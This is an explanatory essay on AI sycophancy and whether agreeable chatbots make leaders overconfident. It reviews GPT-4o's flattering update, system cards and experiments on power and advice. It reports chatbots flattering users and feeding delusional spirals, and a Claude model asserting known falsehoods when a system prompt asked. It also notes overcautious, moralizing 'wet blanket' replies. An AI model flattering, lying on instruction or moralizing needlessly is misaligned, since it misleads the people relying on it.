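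OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, so that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

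OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. A leader who had tested ChatGPT carefully in March could therefore have been consulting a much more agreeable adviser by the end of April without knowing it had changed. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

### What developers have reported since

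The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the faulty update went out. A published rule is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do. System cards, which developers publish to describe how they tested a new model, are more informative, but their summaries cover sycophancy unevenly.

Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Making a model less agreeable can apparently go too far, and a leader who keeps getting discouraging answers may learn to ignore them.

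Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports a related weakness, that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt asked it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged that the lie would do little harm. The organization that sets up a chatbot usually writes the system prompt, so a minister who uses one may never see its instructions.

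Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot more sycophantic by adding one sentence to its system prompt, asking it to help users feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The share of its points that supported the user rose from 62% to 77%. An aide who wanted to please a minister could add a similar instruction to the minister's chatbot.

The seven safety points that open OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) cover subjects such as hacking, misuse and how well people can monitor the model, but not sycophancy. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page advertises the model, the successor to Fable 5.1, as more willing to question inherited conclusions. That claim is about finding faults in software, and challenging an engineer's mistaken diagnosis is different from challenging a minister's favourite plan.

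### Do people want an adviser that agrees?

If users prefer agreement, companies have a commercial reason to supply it. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. Participants also trusted the sycophantic adviser more. In the two experiments for which the paper gives a percentage, they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants in the other two read replies to imaginary disputes.

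However, all three experiments compared an approving adviser with one that disapproved of what the user had done, and none included a neutral adviser. The results show that people prefer approval to criticism, but not that they want more approval than ordinary chatbots already give.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested that by comparing their ordinary chatbot with the more sycophantic one. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again, although this difference was marginally significant. These effects are tiny, but with about 10,000 conversations, the experiment would probably have detected a strong preference for extra flattery. It didn't include a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so it couldn't show whether people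 would have accepted less flattery.

In experiments published in November 2026, Naveed and Fain compared the default version of an AI with one objective version and two sycophantic ones. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of the four versions and had them discuss three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. People rated the objective version lower than the default by 0.78 points out of five for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the default on any of these measures.

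The evidence supports both claims. People penalize an adviser that agrees less than they are used to, but they give little or no reward to one that agrees more. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people using each version, so they could have missed a small preference for extra agreement, but Conlon and Schwardmann's much larger experiment makes such a preference less likely. This pattern could also explain why sycophancy has stayed roughly level since 2024, because a company would gain little approval by increasing it and could lose some by reducing it.

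The GPT-4o trial seems to point the other way, because users appeared to like a version that was more sycophantic than the one it replaced. But the update also made other changes, including to the model's memory and how recent its data was, and users may have liked those.

People may prefer agreement without realising it. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people most often said they wanted truthfulness from AI. In a separate experiment on writing emails, they found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts across the four versions, so users could learn little from their results about which adviser was better. A minister waiting to see how a neighbouring country reacts would have even less evidence for judging an adviser.

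It is also unclear whether people disliked the objective version for disagreeing or for how it disagreed, because Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both. In an experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied style separately from approval, making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Approval raised people's ratings of the replies' quality and their willingness to return, but style had no significant effect on either. A friendlier tone alone may therefore not be enough to make criticism popular, although the experiment didn't test whether tactful criticism does better than blunt criticism.

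## What happens to confidence and accuracy when people take AI advice?

Becoming more confident after talking to an AI does a leader no harm if her accuracy rises to match. To find out whether it does, researchers have to measure both confidence and accuracy, and compare people who talked to an AI with people who did something else. Several teams published such experiments in 2025 and 2026. Agreeable AIs mostly made people more confident, but some of those people did worse than the comparison group and others did better.

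### Guessing a rule from examples

Batista and Griffiths modeled a sycophantic adviser that draws its examples from the user's own guess, and tested the model on 557 people. They adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but the sequence suggests narrower rules, such as "numbers that go up by two".

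Each participant stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed three more numbers, and the participant guessed and rated again. The game ended after the third guess, so everyone had only two new examples to learn from. Chance decided which version of the chatbot each person got. Four of the versions produced these results:

| What the chatbot did | Users who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
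|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chose numbers that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chose numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default, with no instructions on choosing numbers | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A chatbot can produce these results without giving participants false information. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. To disprove the guess, a chatbot might show 2, 8, 14, which fits only the true rule. People using the default chatbot did about as badly as people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses.

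Random examples made people more accurate and much less overconfident. About 30% of the people who saw them found the rule, and the group's average confidence rating finished no higher than 43. Only about 6% of the default chatbot's users found the rule, but their average rating probably finished above 60. This estimate assumes that both groups started about equally confident, which is likely because they had seen the same first three numbers. Ratings can't go below zero, so the group that saw random examples must have started at an average of at least 57.

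Among participants who saw random examples, 16.1% quit before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their guesses. If those who quit were mostly people who had become confused, the random group's results look better than they should. But even if everyone who quit the random group counted as a failure, that group's discovery rate would still be about 25%.

Batista and Griffiths had also predicted that examples chosen to disprove a guess would work better than examples chosen to fit it, but the difference between 14.1% and 8.4% was too small to rule out chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that showing people an unbiased sample helps, but only weak evidence that deliberately contradicting them does.

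The puzzle also suits the theory unusually well, because when a guess is narrower than the truth, examples that fit the guess can never show that it is wrong. And the chatbot was running a game that it would have spoiled by giving away the answer, whereas an adviser who knows about the neighbour's defence treaty is free to mention it.

### Executives forecasting a share price

The number puzzle had low stakes and its players were members of the public. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment on a group closer to real leaders, about 300 managers and executives.

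In the experiment described in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), each executive looked at a chart of the recent share price of Nvidia, a chipmaker whose shares had risen steeply, and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The executives were then randomly split into two groups. One group discussed the forecast with peers, while the other consulted ChatGPT and was told not to talk to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

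The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, and the people who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the peer group's had improved.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues judged overconfidence by whether a forecast included decimals. Someone who predicts $142.37 seems to claim more precision than someone who predicts $140, which would be overprecision in Moore and Healy's terms. Decimals became more common after executives used ChatGPT and less common after discussion. But decimals are a weak measure of overconfidence, because an executive could copy an exact figure from a chatbot without feeling any surer of it. Asking for 90% ranges and counting how many contained the actual price would have been a better test.

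The accuracy result depends heavily on how Nvidia's share price happened to move, because every forecast was about that one share. If it had risen faster, the more optimistic group might have been more accurate. The version of ChatGPT used also had no live market data. And since the experiment had no group whose members reconsidered their forecasts alone, part of the accuracy gap may come from the benefits of discussion, which lets people notice when their forecast is far from everyone else's.

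#### Was it sycophancy?

ChatGPT could have made the executives too optimistic through its own forecasts, even without agreeing with them. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) reports that ChatGPT extrapolates from past returns, forecasting that shares that have done well will keep doing well. It did this even when it had to read the returns off a price chart, and Claude behaved very similarly. The models' forecasts were also higher than the returns investors went on to receive.

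Careful instructions don't remove models' tendency to extrapolate. According to notes on a talk by Clifton Green, published by Princeton (2026), telling models to reason step by step, use a statistical model and specifically beware of extrapolation reduced the effect by at most a third.

An executive who asked about Nvidia without giving an opinion might therefore have received an optimistic answer anyway. Looking at executives who first predicted a fall could separate the two explanations, because a sycophantic adviser would have encouraged that prediction and an extrapolating one would have discouraged it. The average change can't distinguish the explanations, because if most executives were already optimistic, either kind of adviser would have pushed the average up.

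Advice is independent only if its errors come from a different source than the user's own. An executive who expects a steeply rising chart to keep climbing gets no independent check from a model that extrapolates the trend in the same way, but the agreement will still feel like confirmation. However, ChatGPT isn't necessarily worse than executives at judging uncertainty. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* found that ChatGPT's forecasts were much less miscalibrated than executives' survey forecasts.

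### Political opinions

Many of a leader's questions have no answer that anyone can look up later. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied questions of this kind in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*.

In the first study, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Three groups discussed gun control: one with a chatbot told to validate their views, one with a chatbot told to question them, and one with a chatbot given no special instructions. The fourth group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

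According to Tech Policy Press, the validating chatbot made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made views 2.28 points less extreme than in the group that talked about pets. The chatbot without instructions had no significant effect, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to make views more extreme too.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, separated two things that a sycophantic chatbot does: validating people and giving them one-sided facts. Some chatbots supported or challenged people with facts, and others did so without any. When the chatbots gave facts, people ended up with more extreme views after talking to the supportive one than after talking to the challenging one. Without facts, there was no such difference.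 Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but most of the effect on people's opinions came from the one-sided facts.

Nobody can score an opinion on gun control as right or wrong, so these experiments can measure certainty but not calibration. The clearest sign of overconfidence is that people were more inclined to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Moore and Healy would call this overplacement if the higher ratings were undeserved, which they probably were, since a brief chat about healthcare is unlikely to have made anyone more intelligent.

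The effects on opinion were small. If each conversation added four points of certainty, the minister would need seven or eight of them to get from 60% to 90%, and we don't know whether the gains would add up like that. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment, people guessed strangers' ages from photographs, and agreement from an AI stopped adding confidence once they were moderately sure.

### Personal disputes

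The effects were larger when Cheng and colleagues asked about quarrels. In two of their three experiments, participants imagined being someone a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done, then rated how far they were in the right on a seven-point scale. Those who read approval rated themselves higher than those who read disapproval, by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. In the third experiment, where people discussed their own conflicts with a chatbot over eight turns, the gap was 1.04 points.

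Approval also made people less willing to apologize or otherwise mend the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those with a disapproving adviser apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with an approving one.

If the forum's verdict is a fair standard, participants in the imaginary disputes became more confident in a mistaken view. The real conflicts had no such standard. Some of those people may have been in the right, and a disapproving adviser may have persuaded them to apologize unnecessarily.

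Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral adviser, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Suppose someone would have rated herself 4 without advice. If approval raised that to 4.5 and disapproval lowered it to 3.5, the experiment would show a one-point gap, but only half of it would come from sycophancy. If approval did nothing, disapproval could still produce the whole gap. The approving chatbot in the third experiment did at least endorse users about as often as commercial models do.

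Distrust of the source didn't protect people. In one of the experiments with imaginary disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply as lower in quality, but the label made no significant difference to how strongly they felt they were in the right. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, suspicion protected users very well, but those users specifically suspected sycophancy and adjusted for it. A vague distrust of machines seems to protect people much less.

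In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things. They suggest that this helps explain why people became less willing to make amends. The omission would be dangerous in the minister's case, because her plan depends on how the neighbour sees things.

### Advice that reduced errors

Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with 1,510 American participants, and most researchers in the field did not expect the result. Each participant worked through ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings, or deciding how much to share with a stranger. Most tasks had small sums of real money at stake. After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or first talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot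 or a more sycophantic one instructed to help them feel confident. Each person went through all three conditions in a random order.

The ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, whereas reinforcing their leanings would have driven them further apart. The gap between the two sides was about 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's choices on a task vary) without a conversation and 0.22 smaller with one, a reduction of roughly a fifth. The two sides moved closer in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was statistically clear in only ten. They moved apart in one task, which asked how much people would pay for coffee, but that result was borderline.

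On the seven objective tasks, such as estimating the tax bill, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who hadn't, and were 0.14 standard deviations more certain of their final answers. Error and certainty are different things measured on different scales, so the similar size of the two effects doesn't show that confidence rose in step with accuracy. There was no evidence that people became surer that their first leaning had been correct.

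Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the results. About 85% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82% wrongly thought it would push people further towards their leanings. Only six predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would draw people away from their leanings and that extra sycophancy would weaken this effect.

Extra sycophancy weakened the effect, leaving the two sides about as far apart as people who hadn't talked to a chatbot. On the objective tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors less than the ordinary one did but raised certainty more. The difference in errors was not statistically significant in every analysis. This comparison is still the closest to a direct test of whether validation raises confidence more than accuracy, because the two chatbots' instructions differed by a single sentence.

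Three of the tasks offered only two choices, so anyone who wavered could only move towards the other side. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with measures of how certain people were, the main result, an overall shift away from people's leanings, fell from about 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations.

The participants' leanings were also very weak. They had formed them moments earlier, about problems they had never seen before, and had no reputation to protect. Conlon and Schwardmann say sycophancy may do more harm when a decision touches someone's identity or ego. A minister who has told her party for years that a neighbouring country is bluffing has much more to defend than the participants did.

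### How an agreeable answer can change someone's mind

The ordinary chatbot made 62% of its points in favour of the user's leaning, yet people still shifted away from that leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people have usually thought of the arguments for their own side already, so they learn more from the arguments against it.

Suppose the minister's chatbot makes eight points about closing the strait, five in favour and three against. She had already thought of four of the points in favour, but only one of those against. Although the answer favours her plan overall, it gives her one new reason to go ahead and two to hold back. If the points are equally strong, she should become less sure of her plan.

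If the chatbot is more sycophantic and replaces one of the new objections with an argument she already knew, it makes six points in favour and two against, with one new point on each side. She should stay where she was, much as the users of the more sycophantic chatbot did on average. If it also drops the last new objection, the only new argument she hears supports her.

The example assumes that she gives no weight to arguments she already knew. If hearing them again in polished prose makes them more convincing, as it may well do, the balance of arguments shifts towards her plan sooner. But she may know that chatbots tend to agree, and discount the favourable points. Conlon and Schwardmann offer such discounting as another possible explanation for their result.

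A chatbot's choice of points seems to matter more than its compliments. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than the chatbot's agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts moved opinions. In the number puzzle, Batista and Griffiths told a fifth chatbot to praise people enthusiastically but gave it no instructions about which numbers to show. Of its users, 11.8% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of the default chatbot's users. A minister who tells her chatbot to stop flattering her may get an answer with less praise that still omits the treaty.

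### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the comparison group did:

| Experiment | Comparison group | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths, default chatbot | Saw random examples | Much higher | Lower |
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | Talked to peers | Higher, judging by decimals | Lower |
| Rathje and colleagues, validating chatbot | Talked about pets | Higher | No right answer |
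| Cheng and colleagues | Read or heard disapproval from an adviser | Higher | Lower, if the forum was right about the imaginary disputes |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary chatbot | Talked to nobody | Higher | Higher |

The first and last rows are consistent, because a chatbot can be better than nothing and still much worse than an unbiased source. Which comparison applies to a leader depends on what the chatbot replaces. If the minister would otherwise have relied on her hunch alone, she resembles the people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and the chatbot may well help. If she talks to it instead of calling the admiral, the executives' results are a better guide.

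The comparison group can't explain everything, because the executives who used ChatGPT also did worse than their own first forecasts. The adviser's knowledge probably matters too. A chatbot can work out a tax bill from the tax tables, so someone who has misread the tables will gain a lot from asking it. Conlon and Schwardmann found a larger shift among people who had misunderstood a task at first, 0.36 standard deviations against 0.19, though the difference could be due to chance. Next month's share price can't be worked out from a table, so ChatGPT could offer the executives little beyond the trend they had already seen.

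The minister's problem contains questions of both kinds. How long her ships can stay at sea on their fuel is a calculation, and a chatbot with the right figures should make her estimate more accurate. Predicting whether the neighbour's cabinet will lose its nerve is more like predicting the share price. A leader who gets several good answers to the first kind of question may come to trust the chatbot on the second, where it has much less information.

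The advisers also differed in how sycophantic they were. With no special instructions, GPT-4o did not make views on gun control significantly more extreme, and the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment moved people away from their initial leanings. A default chatbot did as much damage as one instructed to confirm people's ideas only in the number puzzle. These results suggest that not every conversation with a normal chatbot will inflate a leader's view. They are more worrying for a leader whose chatbot is instructed to be supportive, or who asks only for arguments on one side.

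In every row of the table, people's measured confidence rose, whether or not their accuracy did. Leaders therefore can't judge whether AI advice was good by whether they feel more confident after the conversation.

### Weeks and months of conversation

None of these experiments followed one belief for longer than a single sitting. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study had several conversations, and the effect was no different in the last five tasks than in the first five. But each task covered a new subject, so nobody went back to the chatbot about the same plan night after night, as the minister did.

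*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, or in which someone declared romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations.

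The logs show that very long, very agreeable conversations can accompany a loss of contact with reality, but not how often this happens or whether the agreement caused it. The participants came forward because something had gone wrong, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. They had no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot for just as long without harm, so sycophancy might be equally common in harmless conversations. The findings are even harder to apply to leaders, because a delusion is clinically defined as a fixed belief that doesn't yield to contrary evidence, whereas the minister's forecast about the strait is plausible and might even be right.

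Long use may also change how people feel about talking to each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. People who used sycophantic AI came to find human company harder work and less rewarding. The research concerned people's closest relationships, so it is a guess that a minister would start to feel the same way about a blunt chief of staff. If she did, the chatbot could keep her from being corrected even when it had not affected her confidence.

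## Why do powerful people already hear too little disagreement?

A minister may stop hearing from a blunt chief of staff long before she starts using a chatbot. Powerful people tend to give too little weight to other people's advice, and their advisers often have reasons to agree with them. An agreeable AI adviser may therefore reduce the disagreement a leader hears by less than it seems to, because she already heard little, or it may remove what remained.

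### Power, confidence and advice

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) tested whether power makes people surer of their judgement and less willing to change it. In one experiment, 254 adults estimated how much money was in each of three jars of coins from photographs. They then spent about two minutes writing, some about a time they had power, some about a time they lacked it, and a control group about their recent meals. Everyone then rated their confidence, saw another person's estimates and gave final answers.

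Researchers measure the use of advice by how far people move towards it. Someone who guesses $20, hears $30 and settles on $22 has moved a fifth of the way, which is a weight of 0.2. If two people are equally well informed, they should usually split the difference, which is a weight of 0.5.

The advice was the correct answer, rounded to the nearest dollar. People who had written about having power gave it a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.26 in the control group and 0.28 among those who had written about lacking power. The first group was also more confident, at 4.3 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.0 and 3.9, although their first guesses were no more accurate.

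Real advice is less reliable than that. In another experiment, See and colleagues asked 126 students to estimate tuition fees at seven universities, then showed them earlier participants' estimates, which varied in quality. Students who had written about having power finished with an average error of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for those who had written about lacking it, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. The result was clearer when the researchers compared these errors with those the students would have made by always averaging their own estimates with the advice. Errors were $1,542 larger than averaging would have produced among students who had written about having power, and $498 larger among the others.

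Students in both groups became more confident after seeing the advice, even though neither group moved far towards it. Every student saw some advice, so the experiment can't show that the advice caused the rise. But it suggests that a leader could ignore most of what she hears in a meeting and still leave more confident.

In a survey of 208 professionals, those who reported having more power at work were also more confident, and their co-workers described them as less open to advice. The link between power and openness to advice was weak, and it was statistically significant only after See and colleagues controlled for other factors, such as how good a leader the co-workers thought the person was.

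*Power and overconfident decision-making* (Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports five experiments in which power led people to make overconfident decisions that lost them money. The effect came from feeling powerful, not from being in a good mood, and it disappeared when people weren't thinking about their power. A minister with guards at her door is probably reminded of her power often.

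The most dramatic results are also the least reliable. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, had 107 students guess people's weights from photographs. Students who had written about having power completely ignored the advice they were given in 65.6% of their judgements, compared with 34.2% in the control group.

In a later experiment, the researchers told participants that their adviser had been either average or among the best 5% of earlier guessers. People who had written about lacking power ignored the average adviser 31% of the time and the expert only 7% of the time. People who had written about having power ignored both more than half the time, and they felt more competitive when the adviser was an expert, as if good advice threatened their position. In the last experiment, everyone wrote about having power. They ignored the expert in 39% of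 their judgements if they expected to compete with that person afterwards, but in only 15% if they expected to cooperate.

Harvard revoked co-author Francesca Gino's tenure in May 2025 after allegations of research misconduct, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies any misconduct, according to Byrne's *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025). Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who collected the data for their joint papers, lists her as involved in all four of these experiments. Her involvement is a reason not to rely on their numbers alone, though it doesn't show that anything is wrong with them. The paper by See and colleagues, which shares no authors with this one, found a much smaller effect in the same direction.

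### How well calibrated are security officials?

Writing about power for a few minutes is very different from holding it. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials, who are much closer to real decisions. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and all were attending advanced courses in military education. They made 63,130 judgements about how likely statements were to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

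When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 57% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman scored each answer by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. An official who says 90% and is right 57% of the time scores about 0.35 (0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9²). Across all their answers the officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them would have done better by saying 50% every time. They did know something, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their excess certainty cancelled out the benefit.

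The officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%. A minister who asks her staff how likely the neighbour is to back down may therefore get a slightly inflated figure even before anyone consults a chatbot.

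None of this shows that power made the officials overconfident, because 775 ordinary respondents who took one of the same surveys were about equally overconfident. This result is compatible with the experiments if power raises confidence only while people are thinking about it, as Fast and colleagues found, since a quiz during a course may not make officials think about their power. A brief writing exercise may also be a poor guide to the effects of a career in government.

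The survey measured quick guesses, and officials who have weeks to study a question may do better. Friedman cites an analysis that found that 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident. But careful staff work doesn't help if a leader decides without it. Friedman gives the example of the George W. Bush administration, which went to war in Iraq on the intuitive assumption that American forces could easily stabilise the country after toppling Saddam Hussein.

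### Do confident people win power?

Power may make leaders confident, or confidence may help people become leaders. The writing experiments randomly assigned people to groups, so they show that feeling powerful can raise confidence, at least for a few minutes. They can't show how much of a real leader's confidence came from having power.

Promotion could produce overconfident leaders even if power had no effect on anyone. Suppose 64 colonels each take three gambles with an even chance of success, and the army promotes those who win all three. About eight of them will become generals. They have no better judgement than the other 56, but each has a perfect record that seems to justify trusting his instincts.

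The survey by See and colleagues only weakly supports this idea. Co-workers rated confident people slightly higher as leaders, with a correlation of 0.20 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Leadership ratings correlated much more strongly with taking advice, at 0.57. But the same co-workers rated both qualities, so people they liked may have scored well on each.

Confidence can also be useful. A minister who sounds doubtful may fail to win over her cabinet, and a founder who judged the odds accurately might never start a company. The Association for Psychological Science's *Power and the Illusion of Control* describes four experiments in which power led people to overestimate their control over events. The researchers suggest this illusion can sometimes help powerful people achieve what seems impossible.

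This defence works best when the outcome depends on the leader's own determination. If the neighbour can see that the minister won't give up, it may be more likely to back down, so her confidence could make her forecast come true. But her confidence has no effect on the neighbour's defence treaty. She can also be determined in public and still ask in private whether the plan will work.

### Why advisers agree

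A leader who feels powerful may quieten the people around her without meaning to. *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick) reports that such leaders dominate the conversation, so their teams communicate less and perform worse. The effect appeared only when the leader formally held the position, because it depends on other people giving way. Many Co-Authors lists Gino as involved in all three of the paper's studies, so the findings warrant the same caution as the experiments on advice.

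Advisers can have good reasons to defer to a leader even when the leader wants the truth. The economist Canice Prendergast explained one in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). In his model, a manager pays a subordinate to investigate a question but can't see how hard he works or check his answer against the truth. She can only compare it with her own findings. If both are investigating the same facts, careful work will tend to bring his answer closer to hers, so rewarding him for a match encourages him to work.

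An analyst has a reason to distort his report when he can guess what the minister thinks. Suppose his research suggests that a standoff in the strait would last 20 days. If he knows nothing about her view, 20 is also his best guess at what she will conclude, so he reports it honestly. If he has heard that she expects 7 days, he can improve his chance of a reward by reporting a number in between, such as 12.

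The minister then gets part of her own opinion back, mixed with her adviser's research, even though neither of them is vain or malicious in this model. She may suspect this, but she can't work out what he found if she doesn't know how much he has heard about her views. If she stopped rewarding him for matching her views, he would be more honest but would have less reason to work hard.

#### Rewarding advisers for results

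Judging advisers by outcomes can still encourage them to agree with a leader, as Robert Axelrod and Scott Page of the University of Michigan show in *Rational sycophants and catastrophic risks* (2026). A rational sycophant is an adviser who supports a plan he expects to be harmful because doing so benefits him. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026), this happens with plans that usually turn out well but are harmful on average.

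Suppose, for example, that closing the strait has a 90% chance of a modest success, worth 1 to the country, and a 10% chance of starting a war, worth −20. On average the country loses 1.1 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20), so an honest adviser would oppose the plan. But the minister gives advisers one point for seeming right in hindsight and takes one away for seeming wrong. An adviser who supports the closure therefore gains 0.8 points on average (0.9 − 0.1), and one who opposes it loses 0.8.

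According to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, rational sycophancy can arise even when the rewards for good advice and the punishments for bad advice are equal in size. With these numbers, the minister would have to punish a failure more than nine times as heavily as she rewards a success before supporting the plan stopped benefiting the adviser, but her power to punish is limited because she can sack someone only once.

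She won't necessarily learn from experience either. If she carries out five independent plans like this, there is a 59% chance that all five succeed. If they do, the rational sycophant will seem to have been right five times and the honest adviser wrong five times. If she promotes people on their records, she will promote the sycophant and give him more influence before the first disaster.

Axelrod and Page apply their model to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Vietnam War and General Motors' decision to keep a faulty ignition switch. They show that advisers could have had rational grounds for supporting these decisions, but not that the advisers actually reasoned this way.

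#### Flattery in companies

Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern used survey data from American companies to study flattery of chief executives in *Set Up for a Fall* (2011). Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement from colleagues were more confident in their own strategic judgement and leadership. They were also less likely to change strategy when their companies performed badly, and the poor performance was more likely to continue.

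Poor results reach every chief executive and give them a reason to change course, so this is important evidence for a loop in which validation makes leaders respond less to bad news. But the validation came from people rather than AI, and the researchers couldn't assign it randomly. Executives who were already sure of themselves may have attracted more flatterers or driven away colleagues who disagreed.

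### When losing power is dangerous

A failing chief executive replaced by the board usually leaves with money and freedom, but an ousted dictator may lose both, or his life. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin theorize in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* that this danger is why repression leads a dictator to value loyalty over competence.

A simplified example shows why a calculating dictator might make that choice. Suppose he must choose between two aides. The competent one would stop 90% of bad plans but has a 5% chance of helping to overthrow him. The loyal one would stop only 50% of bad plans but has a 1% chance of doing so. One plan in four is bad, and each bad plan that goes ahead reduces his payoff by 10.

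The competent aide's better judgement is worth 1 to him on average (0.25 × 0.4 × 10). The loyal aide reduces the chance of an overthrow by four percentage points. If losing power would mean a comfortable retirement, a loss of 10, that reduction is worth only 0.4, so he chooses the competent aide. But if he has jailed so many opponents that losing power would mean prison or death, a loss of 100, the reduction is worth 4 and he chooses the loyal aide. The chance that he carries out a bad plan then rises from 2.5% to 12.5%.

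In the theory, repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. It implies that by the time Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, years of repression had made losing power more dangerous for Vladimir Putin, so he valued loyalty more. When he misjudged the war, better-informed subordinates could not stop him. Egorov and Sonin see the same combination in other disasters, including Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait.

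But a list of disasters can't test the theory, because it leaves out dictators who valued loyalty and avoided catastrophe. The invasion of Ukraine also has other explanations. Axelrod told the Ford School of Public Policy that sycophancy probably contributed to Putin's unwarranted optimism about Ukraine, and to the American president's unwarranted optimism about attacking Iran. He said both men had shown that they reward advisers who agree with them and punish those who don't. In his model with Page, highly competent advisers could have supported the invasion if they thought it would probably succeed.

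### What an AI has instead of a career

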